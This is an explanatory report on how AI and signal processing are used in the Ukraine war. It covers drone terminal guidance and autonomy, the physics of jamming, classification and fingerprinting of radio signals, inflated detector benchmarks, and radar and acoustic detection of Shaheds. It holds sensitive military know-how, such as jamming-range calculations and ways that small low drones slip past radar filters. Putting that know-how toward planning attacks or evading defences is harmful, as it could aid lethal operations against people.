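# AI in electronic warfare, command and battlefield awareness: the experience of the war in Ukraine

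## What does AI do in this war, and why did jamming make it matter?

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the war is now in its fifth year. Both armies fight largely with drones, which scout, carry supplies, drop explosives or fly straight into a target. Many of the attack drones are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots steer using the picture from an onboard camera. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, estimates that drones caused less than 10% of front-line casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025. The estimate seems to rest on an interview with one Ukrainian drone commander, so it is best treated as approximate.

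Artificial intelligence entered the war piece by piece, mostly as software for narrow tasks such as marking vehicles in video or keeping a drone on its target when the pilot's signal fails. Kostiuk and colleagues describe it as an aid that speeds up analysis and navigation while people still decide whether to kill. They relied heavily on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and some companies declined to share technical data.

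### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the military use of the radio spectrum. US doctrine divides it into three branches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022).

Electronic attack disrupts the enemy's use of radio. Its main forms in Ukraine are jamming and spoofing. Jamming transmits noise or other signals so that a receiver cannot pick out the wanted one. Spoofing sends false signals, usually for satellite navigation, that a receiver accepts as real. Electronic support involves listening for emitters (anything that transmits radio energy, from a radar to a soldier's handset) to identify and locate them. Electronic protection keeps one's own signals usable.

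The U.S. Air Force Academy's course slides, *Electronic Warfare*, give two standard examples of protection against jamming. A frequency-hopping radio changes channel in a sequence that both ends know in advance. The US military's SINCGARS radio does so 111 times a second, so a jammer on any one channel disrupts the signal only for brief moments. A spread-spectrum radio uses a code to spread its message across a wide band. The receiver applies the same code to recover the message, which also spreads out the jamming.

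The branches of electronic warfare constantly affect one another. A jammer emits a signal that the enemy can locate, and it can silence friendly radios as easily as hostile ones. Kostiuk and colleagues report that units often have to coordinate their jamming down to the platoon. They also report that Russian interference cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a costly American precision artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

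### From detection to damage assessment

Militaries also use radio for command and control, the process by which commanders receive information, make decisions, and pass orders to units. Much of that work is maintaining a common operational picture, a single shared map of friendly and enemy forces that users update continuously. Ukraine keeps its map in a software system called Delta.

An attack follows a fixed sequence. A sensor detects something, and someone identifies what it is and whose it is. A commander with the necessary authority decides whether to attack and with what. A crew carries out the strike. Then someone assesses the damage, often through a second drone, and judges whether the target needs another hit.

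Delay can ruin the attack at any of these steps. James Andreasen, writing for the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, describes how the US Army usually handles the middle of the sequence: the report goes up to an intelligence section and a headquarters, another cell assigns a weapon, and the order goes back down. By then the vehicle may have driven under trees. Software that finds and sorts targets faster helps with the early steps, but it doesn't help a drone that loses contact with its pilot on the way to the target.

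### Why a piloted drone loses its link near the target

An FPV drone normally depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. The textbook *EW 102* stresses that a jammer has to overpower the receiver. The video receiver is at the ground station, but the command receiver is on the drone, which the pilot is flying straight towards any jammer the target carries.

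Distance does most of the damage. In free space a radio signal spreads out like the skin of an expanding balloon, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means tenfold, 20 dB a hundredfold and 30 dB a thousandfold. If the antennas are equal, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is:

J/S = (jammer power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

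If a drone's pilot transmits at 1 watt from 10 km away and a jammer transmits at 10 watts from 1 km ahead of the drone, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 1,000 times stronger (30 dB). The jammer's higher power accounts for a factor of 10, and its shorter distance for a factor of 100.

Whether that breaks the link depends on how much interference the receiver tolerates. One of the Academy's exercises assumes a receiver that still works when the wanted signal is only 6% as strong as the jamming. In the example it is 0.1%, far too weak. With the same tolerance and the jammer at the target, 11 km from the pilot, the formula shows the link failing after about 6.2 km of flight, 4.8 km short of the target. Better antennas, relay drones and frequency hopping all move that point, but every metre towards the target still weakens the pilot's signal and strengthens the jammer's.

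Radio operators on the ground can overcome jamming by moving closer together, but a drone pilot can't do the same because a strike drone has to fly away from its pilot. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, works through a case in which the signal reaching a receiver from a jammer 4 km away is about twice as strong as the signal from a friendly radio 3 km away. If the friendly radio moves to within roughly 2.5 km, its signal matches the jamming, and any closer it "burns through". If the jammer is 1 km nearer, the radios have to close to 1.9 km.

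Height also matters, because the two antennas need a clear line of sight. An attacking drone drops close to the ground, where hills, trees and buildings block its radio link even if nobody is jamming. TWZ's *Automated terminal attack capability* treats this as just as important a reason for automating the last seconds of flight as the jammers that vehicles now carry. In Warrington's formula for antennas near the ground, signal strength falls with the fourth power of distance, faster than in free space. At equal antenna heights, the jammer's 30 dB advantage would become 50 dB.

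One way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Both sides flew growing numbers of these drones from 2024, though Kostiuk and colleagues note that they are heavier, slower and harder to control. Another way is to put enough AI software on board for the drone to finish the attack by itself when jamming prevents a person on the ground from controlling it.

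### Four layers of AI

Much of this software contains a trained neural network, which is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. For drone video, the network takes in the brightness and colour of each pixel and produces scores for how closely part of the image resembles a tank, a truck or a person. At first the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Engineers then run the network on thousands of images that people have labelled, measure how wrong each score is, and use a procedure that slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network gives useful scores for images that were not in the training set.

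The network learns what a tank looks like from labelled pictures rather than a written rule, so its performance depends on those pictures. If they were all taken in summer, it may do badly in snow. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between training data and actual use "distribution shift". A high score for "tank" means that an image resembles the pictures with that label, but it doesn't prove that a tank is there.

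Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American assistance mission for Ukraine, sorts the AI that Ukraine uses into four layers. He writes as an advocate, since he wants the US Army to license Delta, but he had the chance to watch parts of the system at work.

The broadest use of AI is in ordinary office work. Soldiers use general-purpose AI tools to translate, summarise long documents, draft reports and write software. Andreasen thinks this affects how fast a headquarters works.

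The next group of AI tools helps the crew of a single drone. Software draws a box around a probable vehicle or person on the crew's live display and suggests what it might be. The software may run on the drone or in the control station.

AI also scans many video feeds at once. Vezha, the part of Delta that gathers live drone video, carries far more streams than anyone can watch; one operator Andreasen describes had selected thirty. Avengers, the Ministry of Defence's detection platform, scans connected feeds in the background and sends an alert when it detects a likely piece of equipment. A person reviews the alert, classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows (for example, "car" or "unknown"), and publishes it to the shared map.

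The last use is terminal guidance. A person picks the target or aim point, then onboard software tracks it with computer vision and steers the weapon through the final part of its flight.

A unit can have any of these without the others. A drone with no AI on board can feed video to Avengers, and a drone with terminal guidance can attack a target that another crew found. Only terminal guidance is a direct answer to jamming. The two video layers address a shortage of human attention and would be useful even if radio reception were perfect.

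### Who chooses the target

People apply the phrase "AI drone" to weapons that differ in the most important respect, which is who selects the target.

Under remote control, a pilot both selects the target and steers the drone to it. A fibre-optic drone is also remotely controlled, however resistant it is to jamming.

With terminal guidance, a person selects the target and software completes the approach. The developers of the Russian Tyuvik drone, for example, say it strikes autonomously once an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US think tank. This is the developers' own description, and video of a strike may not be enough to confirm what a drone can do. TWZ looked at footage of supposed AI attacks and could not tell whether the software was following the target or an autopilot was holding course after the link broke. Euromaidan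 Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* explains that the pilot must still fly the drone to a point from which the software can take over. If the link fails several kilometres short, as in the calculation above, there may be no target in view to lock on to.

With autonomous selection, a weapon, once activated, searches for a target and attacks it without further human action. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (July 2026) described a version of the Russian Molniya drone that has a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna, and that handles navigation, target search and the final attack itself. Ukraine had shot one down. Some of the detail came from Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare. The missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot was steering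 by radio, but much weaker evidence of how the software picks a target or how often it picks the right one.

Andreasen calls systems that search for, select and attack targets entirely on their own "uncommon", and in most of the systems he describes, a person still selects the target.

### From 2022 to late 2026

Kostiuk and colleagues trace the technical race up to 2025, which went roughly like this:

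- In spring 2022 Ukrainian units used commercial DJI Mavic quadcopters to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away. Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers, and Ukraine responded with signal amplifiers and remote antennas.
- In early 2023 FPV drones added the ability to strike. Over the year jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kg.
- In March 2024 Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision, by the Institute for the Study of War's dating. Ukrainian companies built more than 2 million FPV drones that year, and Russia began mass production of fibre-optic models in November.
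- In May 2025 Tyuvik's developers announced serial production. Both target recognition and guidance software spread during the year.

The defence ministry's leadership also changed in 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, previously the minister for digital transformation, became defence minister on 14 January, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Mykhailo Fedorov is confirmed as Ukraine's new defence minister* (2026). The prime minister's resignation on 14 July brought down the whole cabinet, and two days later President Volodymyr Zelensky replaced Fedorov with Yevhenii Khmara, a former acting head of the security service. The Institute for the Study of War counted protests against the dismissal in at least 18 cities. Beskrestnov, one of the ministry's best-known specialists in drones and jamming, stopped assisting it.

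Parliament confirmed Khmara on 19 August with 312 votes, according to ArmyInform's *Yevhenii Khmara Appointed Minister of Defence of Ukraine* (2026). In his speech that day, he promised more technology and did not suggest he would depart from Fedorov's course, according to the summary by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *312 votes in favor*. He was still minister on 30 October, when *"We need asymmetric effect," Defense Minister Khmara says* (Mukhina, 2026) reported new state grants for Ukrainian-built radars and air-to-air missiles.

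The fighting continues. A Russian push towards the town of Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, had failed to break through by the start of December, while the United States brokered another round of talks (Meduza, 2026, *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle*). Russia was also stepping up its strikes on Kyiv and other cities (Bern, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*). On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told journalists that his forces were on the offensive on two fronts (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*).

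## How does AI help to find, identify and jam radio signals?

Before soldiers can jam a drone's link, take cover from the drone or find its pilot, they have to pick its signal out of everything else on the air. Near the front, that includes the radios, radars, drones and jammers of both armies. Machine learning helps mainly to identify what kind of signal a receiver has picked up, while most of the other steps still rely on older mathematics.

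### From antenna to alert

The usual receiver is a software-defined radio, which converts the incoming wave into numbers early and processes them in software. It amplifies and filters the wave, shifts it to a lower frequency and measures it at regular intervals, often millions of times a second. Each measurement, or sample, is a pair of numbers that together record the wave's strength and its phase (how far it is through its cycle).

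Software then usually turns the samples into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brighter points where there is more power. It cuts the samples into short slices and applies a Fourier transform to each, which calculates how much power the slice contains at each frequency. Longer slices can separate signals that are closer in frequency, but they blur together anything that happens within the slice. A slice of 1 millisecond can separate two signals about 1,000 hertz apart, while a slice of 10 milliseconds can separate signals about 100 hertz apart.

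Different transmissions leave different shapes in the picture. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) describes two that drones commonly produce. A control link that hops between frequencies leaves scattered narrow peaks, while a digital video link fills a wide, flat band.

The next step is to decide whether there is a signal at all. The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the power passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches weaker signals but also more noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, Shulman gives the standard relation as:

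detection rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation, and d is how far the signal lifts the average reading, in standard deviations of the noise. If an operator accepts false alarms on 1% of slices, the detector catches 95% of signals when d is 4 but only 37% when d is 2. Even 1% can be a lot, since a receiver that checks 1,000 slices a minute will raise ten false alarms a minute when no signal is present.

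A neural network can then classify whatever passed the threshold. *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2020) compares this to finding and naming objects in a photograph, and the training works the same way, with labelled spectrograms instead of labelled pictures. Some designs skip the spectrogram. Farkas, Fazekas and colleagues (2026), in *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system*, arranged 65,536 consecutive signal strengths row by row in a square grid. Analogue video repeats line after line, so it produces regular stripes that a very small network can learn. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, which separate software compares with a cut-off to determine whether to sound an alert, log the detection or switch on a countermeasure.

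### Locating the emitter

One common way to work out where a signal comes from is direction finding. A receiver with several antennas compares the phase of the wave at each one and calculates the direction of arrival. This gives a line on the map, and the emitter should be where the lines from two receivers cross. An error of one degree puts the line about 175 metres off at a distance of 10 km, and reflections from buildings can make the error much larger.

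The other method compares arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches receiver A four microseconds before receiver B, the emitter is 1,200 metres closer to A. The points on the map that fit that description form a curve called a hyperbola. A third receiver supplies a second curve, and the emitter lies where the two cross. The receivers need closely matched clocks, because an error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 30 metres. They also need a data link to compare the same stretch of signal.

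None of this requires AI, though a classifier can help beforehand by sorting out which signals are worth locating. Above all, the method needs receivers in many places, and Kostiuk and colleagues point out that software-defined radios could turn ordinary military vehicles and even drones into receivers.

A radio fix locates a transmitter, which may not be where a person is. A fix on a drone's video signal locates the drone, while a fix on the control signal locates the pilot's antenna, which may be some distance from the pilot.

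### Recognising the type of signal

A transmitter sends information by changing some property of a radio wave, and the way it does this is called modulation. AM radio varies the wave's strength and FM varies its frequency. Digital links switch between fixed combinations of strength and phase, and faster schemes use more combinations, spaced closer together. Knowing the modulation narrows down what an unknown transmitter might be.

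Engineers used to design the tests that identify a signal's modulation by hand. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, compared that approach, which reduced each example to 28 statistics, with neural networks that took in the raw samples. On 11 fairly simple modulations with a strong signal, the best network identified 99.8% correctly and the older method 94.6%. The harder test used 24 modulations sent between two real radios in a laboratory. With the signal about ten times as strong as the noise (10 dB), a network trained on such recordings identified 95.6% correctly.

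Weak signals were harder to recognise. The simulated examples went down to −20 dB, where the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal, and O’Shea and colleagues did not expect anything near full accuracy across that range. AM and FM remained recognisable in far more noise than the densely packed digital schemes. The signal strength needed for reliable recognition varied by about 18 dB between modulations, a factor of more than 60.

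Two other results matter more for a war. Networks trained only on simulated signals were 64% to 80% accurate on real ones, even though the two radios stood almost side by side. Retraining the last few layers on real recordings recovered about ten percentage points. The networks also did little better than guess until they had 4,000 to 8,000 training examples, and their accuracy kept improving up to about a million. No army would have a million labelled examples of a radio that the enemy had introduced a week earlier.

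### Recognising the individual transmitter

Two radios of the same model never transmit in exactly the same way. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, describe the main differences. The circuits that combine the two components of the signal are slightly out of balance, the amplifier distorts strong signals in its own way, and the transmitter runs a little off its nominal frequency. A neural network can learn these flaws as a fingerprint. An intelligence officer could use it to recognise a radar that left one sector yesterday and appeared in another today.

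Hills and buildings also distort the signal by reflecting it, and the receiver adds flaws of its own, so a network may learn the combination of transmitter, surroundings and receiver rather than the transmitter alone. He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 85% to 9% when the training and test recordings came from different environments, and a finding that a small change in the receiver can reduce accuracy by about 20%. Their own method corrects for both effects and was more than 90% accurate, but in a test with twelve simulated Wi-Fi transmitters and a signal about 250 times as strong as the noise. A change of frequency can have a similar effect. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (Han, 2026) cites earlier research in which a network trained on one channel could fall to near chance on a distant one, and recovered only when the training covered several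 channels.

Han also tested whether such systems recognise the individual radio or only its model. Using recordings of 134 Wi-Fi devices from four hardware generations, Han trained a classifier to tell the generations apart and tested it only on devices absent from training, then repeated this with 999 random groupings of the same sizes. The classifier scored better on the real generations than on any random grouping. The same was true for 15 low-power radios of three models. Radios from the same hardware family therefore seem to share a weak signature in their signals, though Han could not rule out that the recording arrangements caused some of the effect.

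A further test used 122 radios of one model, so differences between models could not explain the result. The signal carried at least 3.3 of the 6.9 bits of information needed to identify the radio, roughly enough to narrow 122 candidates to 12. But each radio had only one recording session, so some of that information may reflect the session rather than the radio.

Fingerprinting therefore works best when the receiver and transmitters stay in place. Following a mobile transmitter along a front is close to the worst case, because the location, the surroundings and often the receiver all change. Recognising the type of equipment looks more realistic than recognising the individual transmitter.

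### Sorting radar pulses

Many radars transmit short pulses, and a receiver collects the pulses of every radar in range as one mixed stream. Software has to sort this stream into one sequence per radar before anyone can identify the radars.

According to *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026), a receiver usually starts by reducing each pulse to a short record of its arrival time, frequency, length, direction and strength. The classical method then counts how often each time gap between pulses occurs. If one radar transmits every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700, those two gaps stand out as peaks in the count. Modern radars disrupt this method by deliberately varying the interval, and missing or stray pulses disrupt it further.

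To sort pulses by radar, Agnihotri and Kaur trained a network to place each pulse at a point in an abstract space, with pulses from the same radar close together and pulses from different radars far apart. A second program looks for clusters of points and treats each cluster as one radar. It can leave stray pulses out, and it doesn't need a list of radars. A conventional classifier can only assign pulses to radars on a fixed list, which doesn't work here because in practice nobody knows how many radars are transmitting or whether the list includes them.

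The test used a synthetic dataset from the Alan Turing Institute in London. On average, about nine radars were active in each batch of 256 pulses. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.58, which means it still put many pulses in the wrong group. F1 combines recall (the share of real items found) and precision (the share of findings that are correct), and a perfect score is 1. The process handled about 15,000 pulses a second, enough for about fifteen radars that each send a pulse every millisecond.

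The data were synthetic because governments keep real radar intercepts secret. Military systems may do much better than 0.58, but outsiders cannot check.

### Drone detectors and unfamiliar signals

Published accuracies for drone-signal detectors are high. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) lists earlier results of 97.8% for detecting drones and 99.1% for identifying them. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) describes another system that identified small drones with 96.3% accuracy when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise. Its accuracy fell as the signal weakened, and the test included no interference from other transmitters, which is unrealistic for a battlefield.

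The way researchers produce these figures can also inflate them. They typically make a few long recordings, cut them into thousands of short pieces, and divide the pieces at random between training and testing. Pieces of one recording share background noise and reflections, so a network can score well by recognising the recording without learning much about the drone.

Shulman measured the effect on DroneRF, a widely used public dataset. After Shulman merged simultaneous captures of the same flight, the dataset contained only ten independent recordings: four each of two drone types, one of a third, and one of the background with no drone. When Shulman split pieces of the recordings at random between training and testing, a classifier told the first two types apart with an F1 score of 0.74. When Shulman held back whole recordings for the test, the score fell to 0.46, no better than chance.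 The score for detecting whether any drone was present barely changed, but this isn't very reassuring, because the only background recording had to be used in both training and testing.

The result was even starker with simulated data. Shulman set up a task in which no method could be right more than about 65% of the time on new recordings, but the random split gave accuracies of up to 100%.

Farkas and colleagues, some of whom work in the electronic warfare department of a Budapest university, went on to test their detectors live. They started with about 20 seconds of video signal from one FPV transmitter and a similar length of background. They turned this into some 40,000 images by shifting the pieces in time, stretching them slightly and adding noise. They trained 18 networks, and all scored about 99% or better on images held back from training. They then tested each network live on an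 FPV drone that was not in the training data, using 500 samples with its transmitter on and 500 with it off.

Nine of the 18 networks scored exactly 50%. Six of those never detected the drone, and the other three always reported one. Three networks made no mistakes. Larger networks did not reliably perform better. The largest had more than 2 million adjustable weights and a perfect offline score but scored 54% live, while one of the three that made no mistakes had only 1,077 weights.

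Some of the failures look fixable. One of the networks that reported a drone all the time still gave higher scores when the drone was transmitting, so a different cut-off would have separated the two cases completely. Its cut-off suited the old transmitter but not the new one. However, a unit at the front would have to find this out for itself, ideally before the first attack. The three perfect scores come from one drone in one position, so they don't show that those networks would cope with a third transmitter.

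A detector can also fail in a situation that its designers left out. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, recorded three commercial drones indoors from about two metres away. They first trained a detector to distinguish a drone linked to its controller from ordinary background. It recognised a linked drone in 59 of 60 cases and rejected all 20 background scans. When the controller was on but the drone was off, the detector wrongly reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans.

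Upadhyay and colleagues added this case to the training, let the detector answer "undecided" and set it to keep false reports from lone controllers rare. Such reports fell from 35% of scans to 5%, but the share of linked drones the detector confirmed also fell, from 90% to 40%, and it left 42% of all scans undecided. Nearly all the trouble came from one drone model, for which the ordinary detector raised the alarm 70% of the time whether the aircraft was on or off.

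Speed was also a limitation. Even a shortened scan took 29 seconds on their equipment, and a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 800 metres in that time.

All these detectors rely on the drone's radio transmissions, so they cannot detect a drone that flies autonomously in radio silence or sends its video through a fibre-optic cable.

### Cognitive electronic warfare

A conventional jammer either covers a fixed set of frequencies or looks up each signal in a library where engineers have paired known signals with responses. Cognitive electronic warfare aims to replace the library with a system that senses the signals around it, chooses a response, observes the result and adjusts. One way to build such a system is reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours those that earned a higher score.

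An AI system that learns to jam needs to know whether its jamming worked, which is hard to measure in battle because the effect occurs at the enemy's receiver, away from the jammer. Engineers in a laboratory can connect to the receiver and count the errors, but a system in the field has only indirect signs. A drone's video signal may disappear because the jamming worked, or because the drone dropped behind a hill, hit its target or changed channel. If the video continues, the jamming may still have cut the separate command link, and the drone may be flying on without control. The jammer's transmission can also drown out its own receiver, so it may have to pause to listen, and each pause gives the enemy's link a chance to recover.

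Results from the front don't establish whether machine learning improves a jammer either. If fewer drones reach their targets after a unit receives a new jammer, the reason may be that the weather changed or that the enemy's best pilots moved to another sector. A fair test would switch the learning on and off at random over many attacks and compare the results, but this would be hard for soldiers to do under fire.

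Signals missing from the training data are the hardest case. An ordinary classifier divides its score among the labels it has, so it may give a new signal a high score for the known signal it most resembles. The system would then choose a response meant for that known signal. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) partly addresses this with a network that classifies a signal in stages, each depending on the one before, and flags signals unlike its training data. Its designers trained it on simulations, refined it on measured signals, and demonstrated it with one transmitter and one receiver.

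A flag is useful, but it means only that the system has no prepared response. The system can then spread noise over a wide band, but if the same power covers a band ten times as wide, only a tenth of it lands on the enemy's channel. Or it can try plausible responses one by one. If there are 20 and each takes half a second to try and judge, working through them all takes ten seconds, during which a drone at 100 km/h flies nearly 280 metres. The enemy can also change the signal again once a response starts to work.

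### What the two armies use

There is little public evidence that either side has fielded detectors or jammers that use machine learning. In their chapter on electronic warfare, Kostiuk and colleagues name no jammer or detector in service that runs a trained network. They list cognitive electronic warfare among what Ukraine must plan for, and warn that Ukraine's current low-cost systems may soon fail against Russia's newer radio links. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) treats AI mainly as a way for drones to get around jamming, and judges that neither army was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. Some systems may be secret, since neither army has a reason to publish how its jammers select targets.

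Much of what this equipment does doesn't require AI. A simple drone detector can scan a list of channels and beep when it finds a strong signal. A better one can look for the repeating structure of analogue video by comparing the signal with a delayed copy of itself. Farkas and colleagues included this older method in their live test, where it scored 100%, as did the best three neural networks. But it took about 12 milliseconds per decision, while a small network took less than one, and their earlier experiments had shown that it was sensitive to noise and distortion. They have built one of their networks into a rugged portable case. This is a documented use of machine learning, but the device is a Hungarian prototype and is not known to be in use at the front.

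Intercepting drone video needs even less AI. Analogue FPV video is generally unencrypted, so a receiver tuned to the right channel can display what the pilot sees, much as a television would. Soldiers watch the screen themselves, and if they recognise their own trench, they know they have seconds to take cover.

Networked jammers depend mostly on how they are organised. A central program that switches on the nearest jammer for a channel when a sensor reports activity there is automatic, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the Russian system as centralised and hierarchical, with powerful jammers at army and fleet level that create large zones of suppression. Ukraine's effort is less centralised and concentrates on the area near the front, which causes coordination problems. They also suggest that radios and jammers built on the same software-defined equipment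 could in theory avoid interfering with each other.

Where jammers are placed also matters. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia had put its jammers along the front line instead of near the likely targets, so drones already had trouble staying connected after launch.

Manufacturers can label any of this equipment "AI", but the label is informative only if they say what the neural network is used to decide and show how it performs on transmitters that were not in its training data.

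The speed at which each side changes its signals has shaped the contest. When one army's drones use a set of channels, the other army records the signals, builds matching jammers and detectors, and sends them to the front. The drone makers then switch channels or alter the link, and the jammers lose much of their value until someone updates them. Kostiuk and colleagues report that units able to detect interference and change frequency in real time survived longer, and they attribute Ukraine's advantage more to adaptation than to equipment. The same thing happened with satellite navigation. A Kyiv research institute told the researchers that Russia had fitted receivers with more elaborate antennas that resist ordinary jamming, and that this pushed Ukraine towards spoofing and corrupted data.

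Software-defined radios speed up the cycle for both sides, because a unit can change what a radio does without replacing it. Kostiuk and colleagues describe engineers who record an enemy signal and use software to design a response that needs less power than plain noise. This process resembles the cognitive loop, but it can involve people and take much longer.

Each turn of the cycle exposes a trained network to signals that differ from its training data (a distribution shift). Farkas and colleagues therefore worked from a 20-second recording, looking for a way to build a detector quickly from whatever a unit had captured. Half of their networks failed on the first unfamiliar transmitter, even in a quiet test without deliberate deception.

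## How are incoming drones and missiles detected and tracked?

Radio receivers can't detect a drone that flies in radio silence, but it still reflects radar waves and makes noise. Ukraine uses both to track the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds and launches at Ukrainian cities, often by the hundred. Most Shaheds have a propeller at the back, but a growing number have jet engines. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller-driven Shaheds and similar drones or decoys shot down that month, and 2,688 jet-powered ones.

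### Why radar misses small, low drones

A radar transmits pulses and times their echoes. Each pulse spreads out on its way to the target and its echo spreads out on the way back, so the strength of the returning signal falls with the fourth power of distance. If a drone reflects a ten-thousandth as much as a large aircraft, a radar that detects the aircraft at 200 km will detect the drone at only 20 km.

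Small radars for front-line use have much shorter ranges. The manufacturer Almaz-Antey says its Sokol radar detects an FPV drone at 2 km and a fixed-wing drone at 5 km, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers 2 km in 72 seconds.

*A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026) explains that low flight shortens the warning further because the curve of the Earth hides the drone. Over flat ground, a radar antenna 10 metres up can detect an aircraft at 5,000 metres from about 300 km away, but a drone at 50 metres from only about 42 km. Hills or buildings can hide the drone for longer.

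The ground also sends back echoes, known as clutter, which are usually far stronger than the drone's. Radars filter them out using the Doppler effect. An object raises the frequency of its echo when it moves towards the radar and lowers it when it moves away. For a radar working at 10 gigahertz, a drone approaching at 15 metres a second shifts the echo by 1,000 hertz. The filter discards echoes with little or no shift, which removes the ground but also any drone that is hovering or flying across the beam. If engineers narrow the filter to keep slow drones, the radar also shows traffic and swaying branches.

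Birds also get through the filter. Small drones reflect about as much radar energy as birds, according to experiments cited in *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) adds that drones and birds can have nearly identical speeds and flight paths, which may cause many false alarms.

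### Telling a drone from a bird

The propellers are the best clue that a radar target is a drone. On a drone flying at 15 metres a second, the tip of a 12 cm blade turning 100 times a second moves at about 75 metres a second. One side of the propeller swings towards the radar while the other swings away, so the echo contains weak extra frequencies up to about 5,000 hertz above and below the frequency reflected by the drone's body. These briefly strengthen each time a blade is side-on to the beam, which happens 200 times a second with two blades. Engineers call this pattern a micro-Doppler signature. A bird's wings also produce one, but they beat far more slowly than propellers turn.

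A neural network can classify a spectrogram of the echo as drone or bird, just as it classifies radio signals. *AirGuard* (2026) combined the micro-Doppler signature with a range profile, which records how strongly each slice of the target, from front to back, reflects the signal. The combined classifier was more than 98% accurate on every type of drone and bird in the test. A classifier using only micro-Doppler did badly on eagles, perhaps because they glide so much, while one using only the range profile struggled with seagulls, owls and one model of drone.

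The experiment also showed that accuracy depends heavily on the training examples. When the training set contained only two quadcopters, crows and eagles, accuracy fell to 67% on a six-rotor drone and to 4% on an electric aircraft made by the Chinese company Ehang, which the network nearly always mistook for a bird. Results in this field may also overstate how well the method works because, according to the 2024 overview, most studies had used simulated echoes.

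Jet-powered Shaheds have no propeller to produce these flashes, though no bird flies as fast as they do.

### Ukraine's microphones

Radar transmits radio signals, so the enemy can locate and attack it. UNITED24 Media, a government-linked Ukrainian outlet, reports in *Sky Fortress* that Russian forces quickly destroyed Ukrainian radars in 2022. Microphones can detect drones without transmitting a search signal, and the Shahed's engine is loud enough to be compared to a lawnmower.

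Sky Fortress is the larger of Ukraine's two best-known acoustic networks. *Ukraine conflict*, Petrov's article for the defence publisher Janes, describes its first sensors, which engineers began installing in the winter of 2022. Each was a box about 30 cm square and 5 cm deep with an ordinary Android phone inside. The phone recorded sound continuously and sent data over the mobile network to Virazh, Ukraine's air-defence command system. The developers have since switched to purpose-built electronics. Zvook, the smaller network, has a different maker, its representative told CPM Defence Network for *Ein genauerer Blick auf Litauens akustisches Drohnendetektionssystem „Sky Fortress“* (2026).

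To recognise a sound, software can again start from a spectrogram. A piston engine produces a low tone and overtones at multiples of its frequency, which appear as evenly spaced lines. Distance changes the spectrogram because air absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones. AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles* reports that Zvook's developers found that a distant missile sounds completely different from the same missile close by. Recordings from the internet did not always help, so the developers asked the military to help them record missiles flying past.

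Public figures for Sky Fortress have changed little since 2025:

- In July 2024 Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) reported almost 10,000 sensors, at less than $500 each.
- By July 2025 UNITED24 Media's count was 14,000, at $400 to $1,000 each. An engineer on the project said that NATO had committed money for 15,000 newer ones.
- In October 2026, when Lithuania announced a pilot deployment, Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures.

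At those prices, 14,000 sensors would cost between $5.6 million and $14 million. In Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system*, Tom Goffus, a senior NATO official, put the cost of covering the whole country up to 1,000 metres at less than 50 million euros. The higher figure may include installation, communications and software. Both figures are small for air defence, where a single Patriot missile costs at least $4 million.

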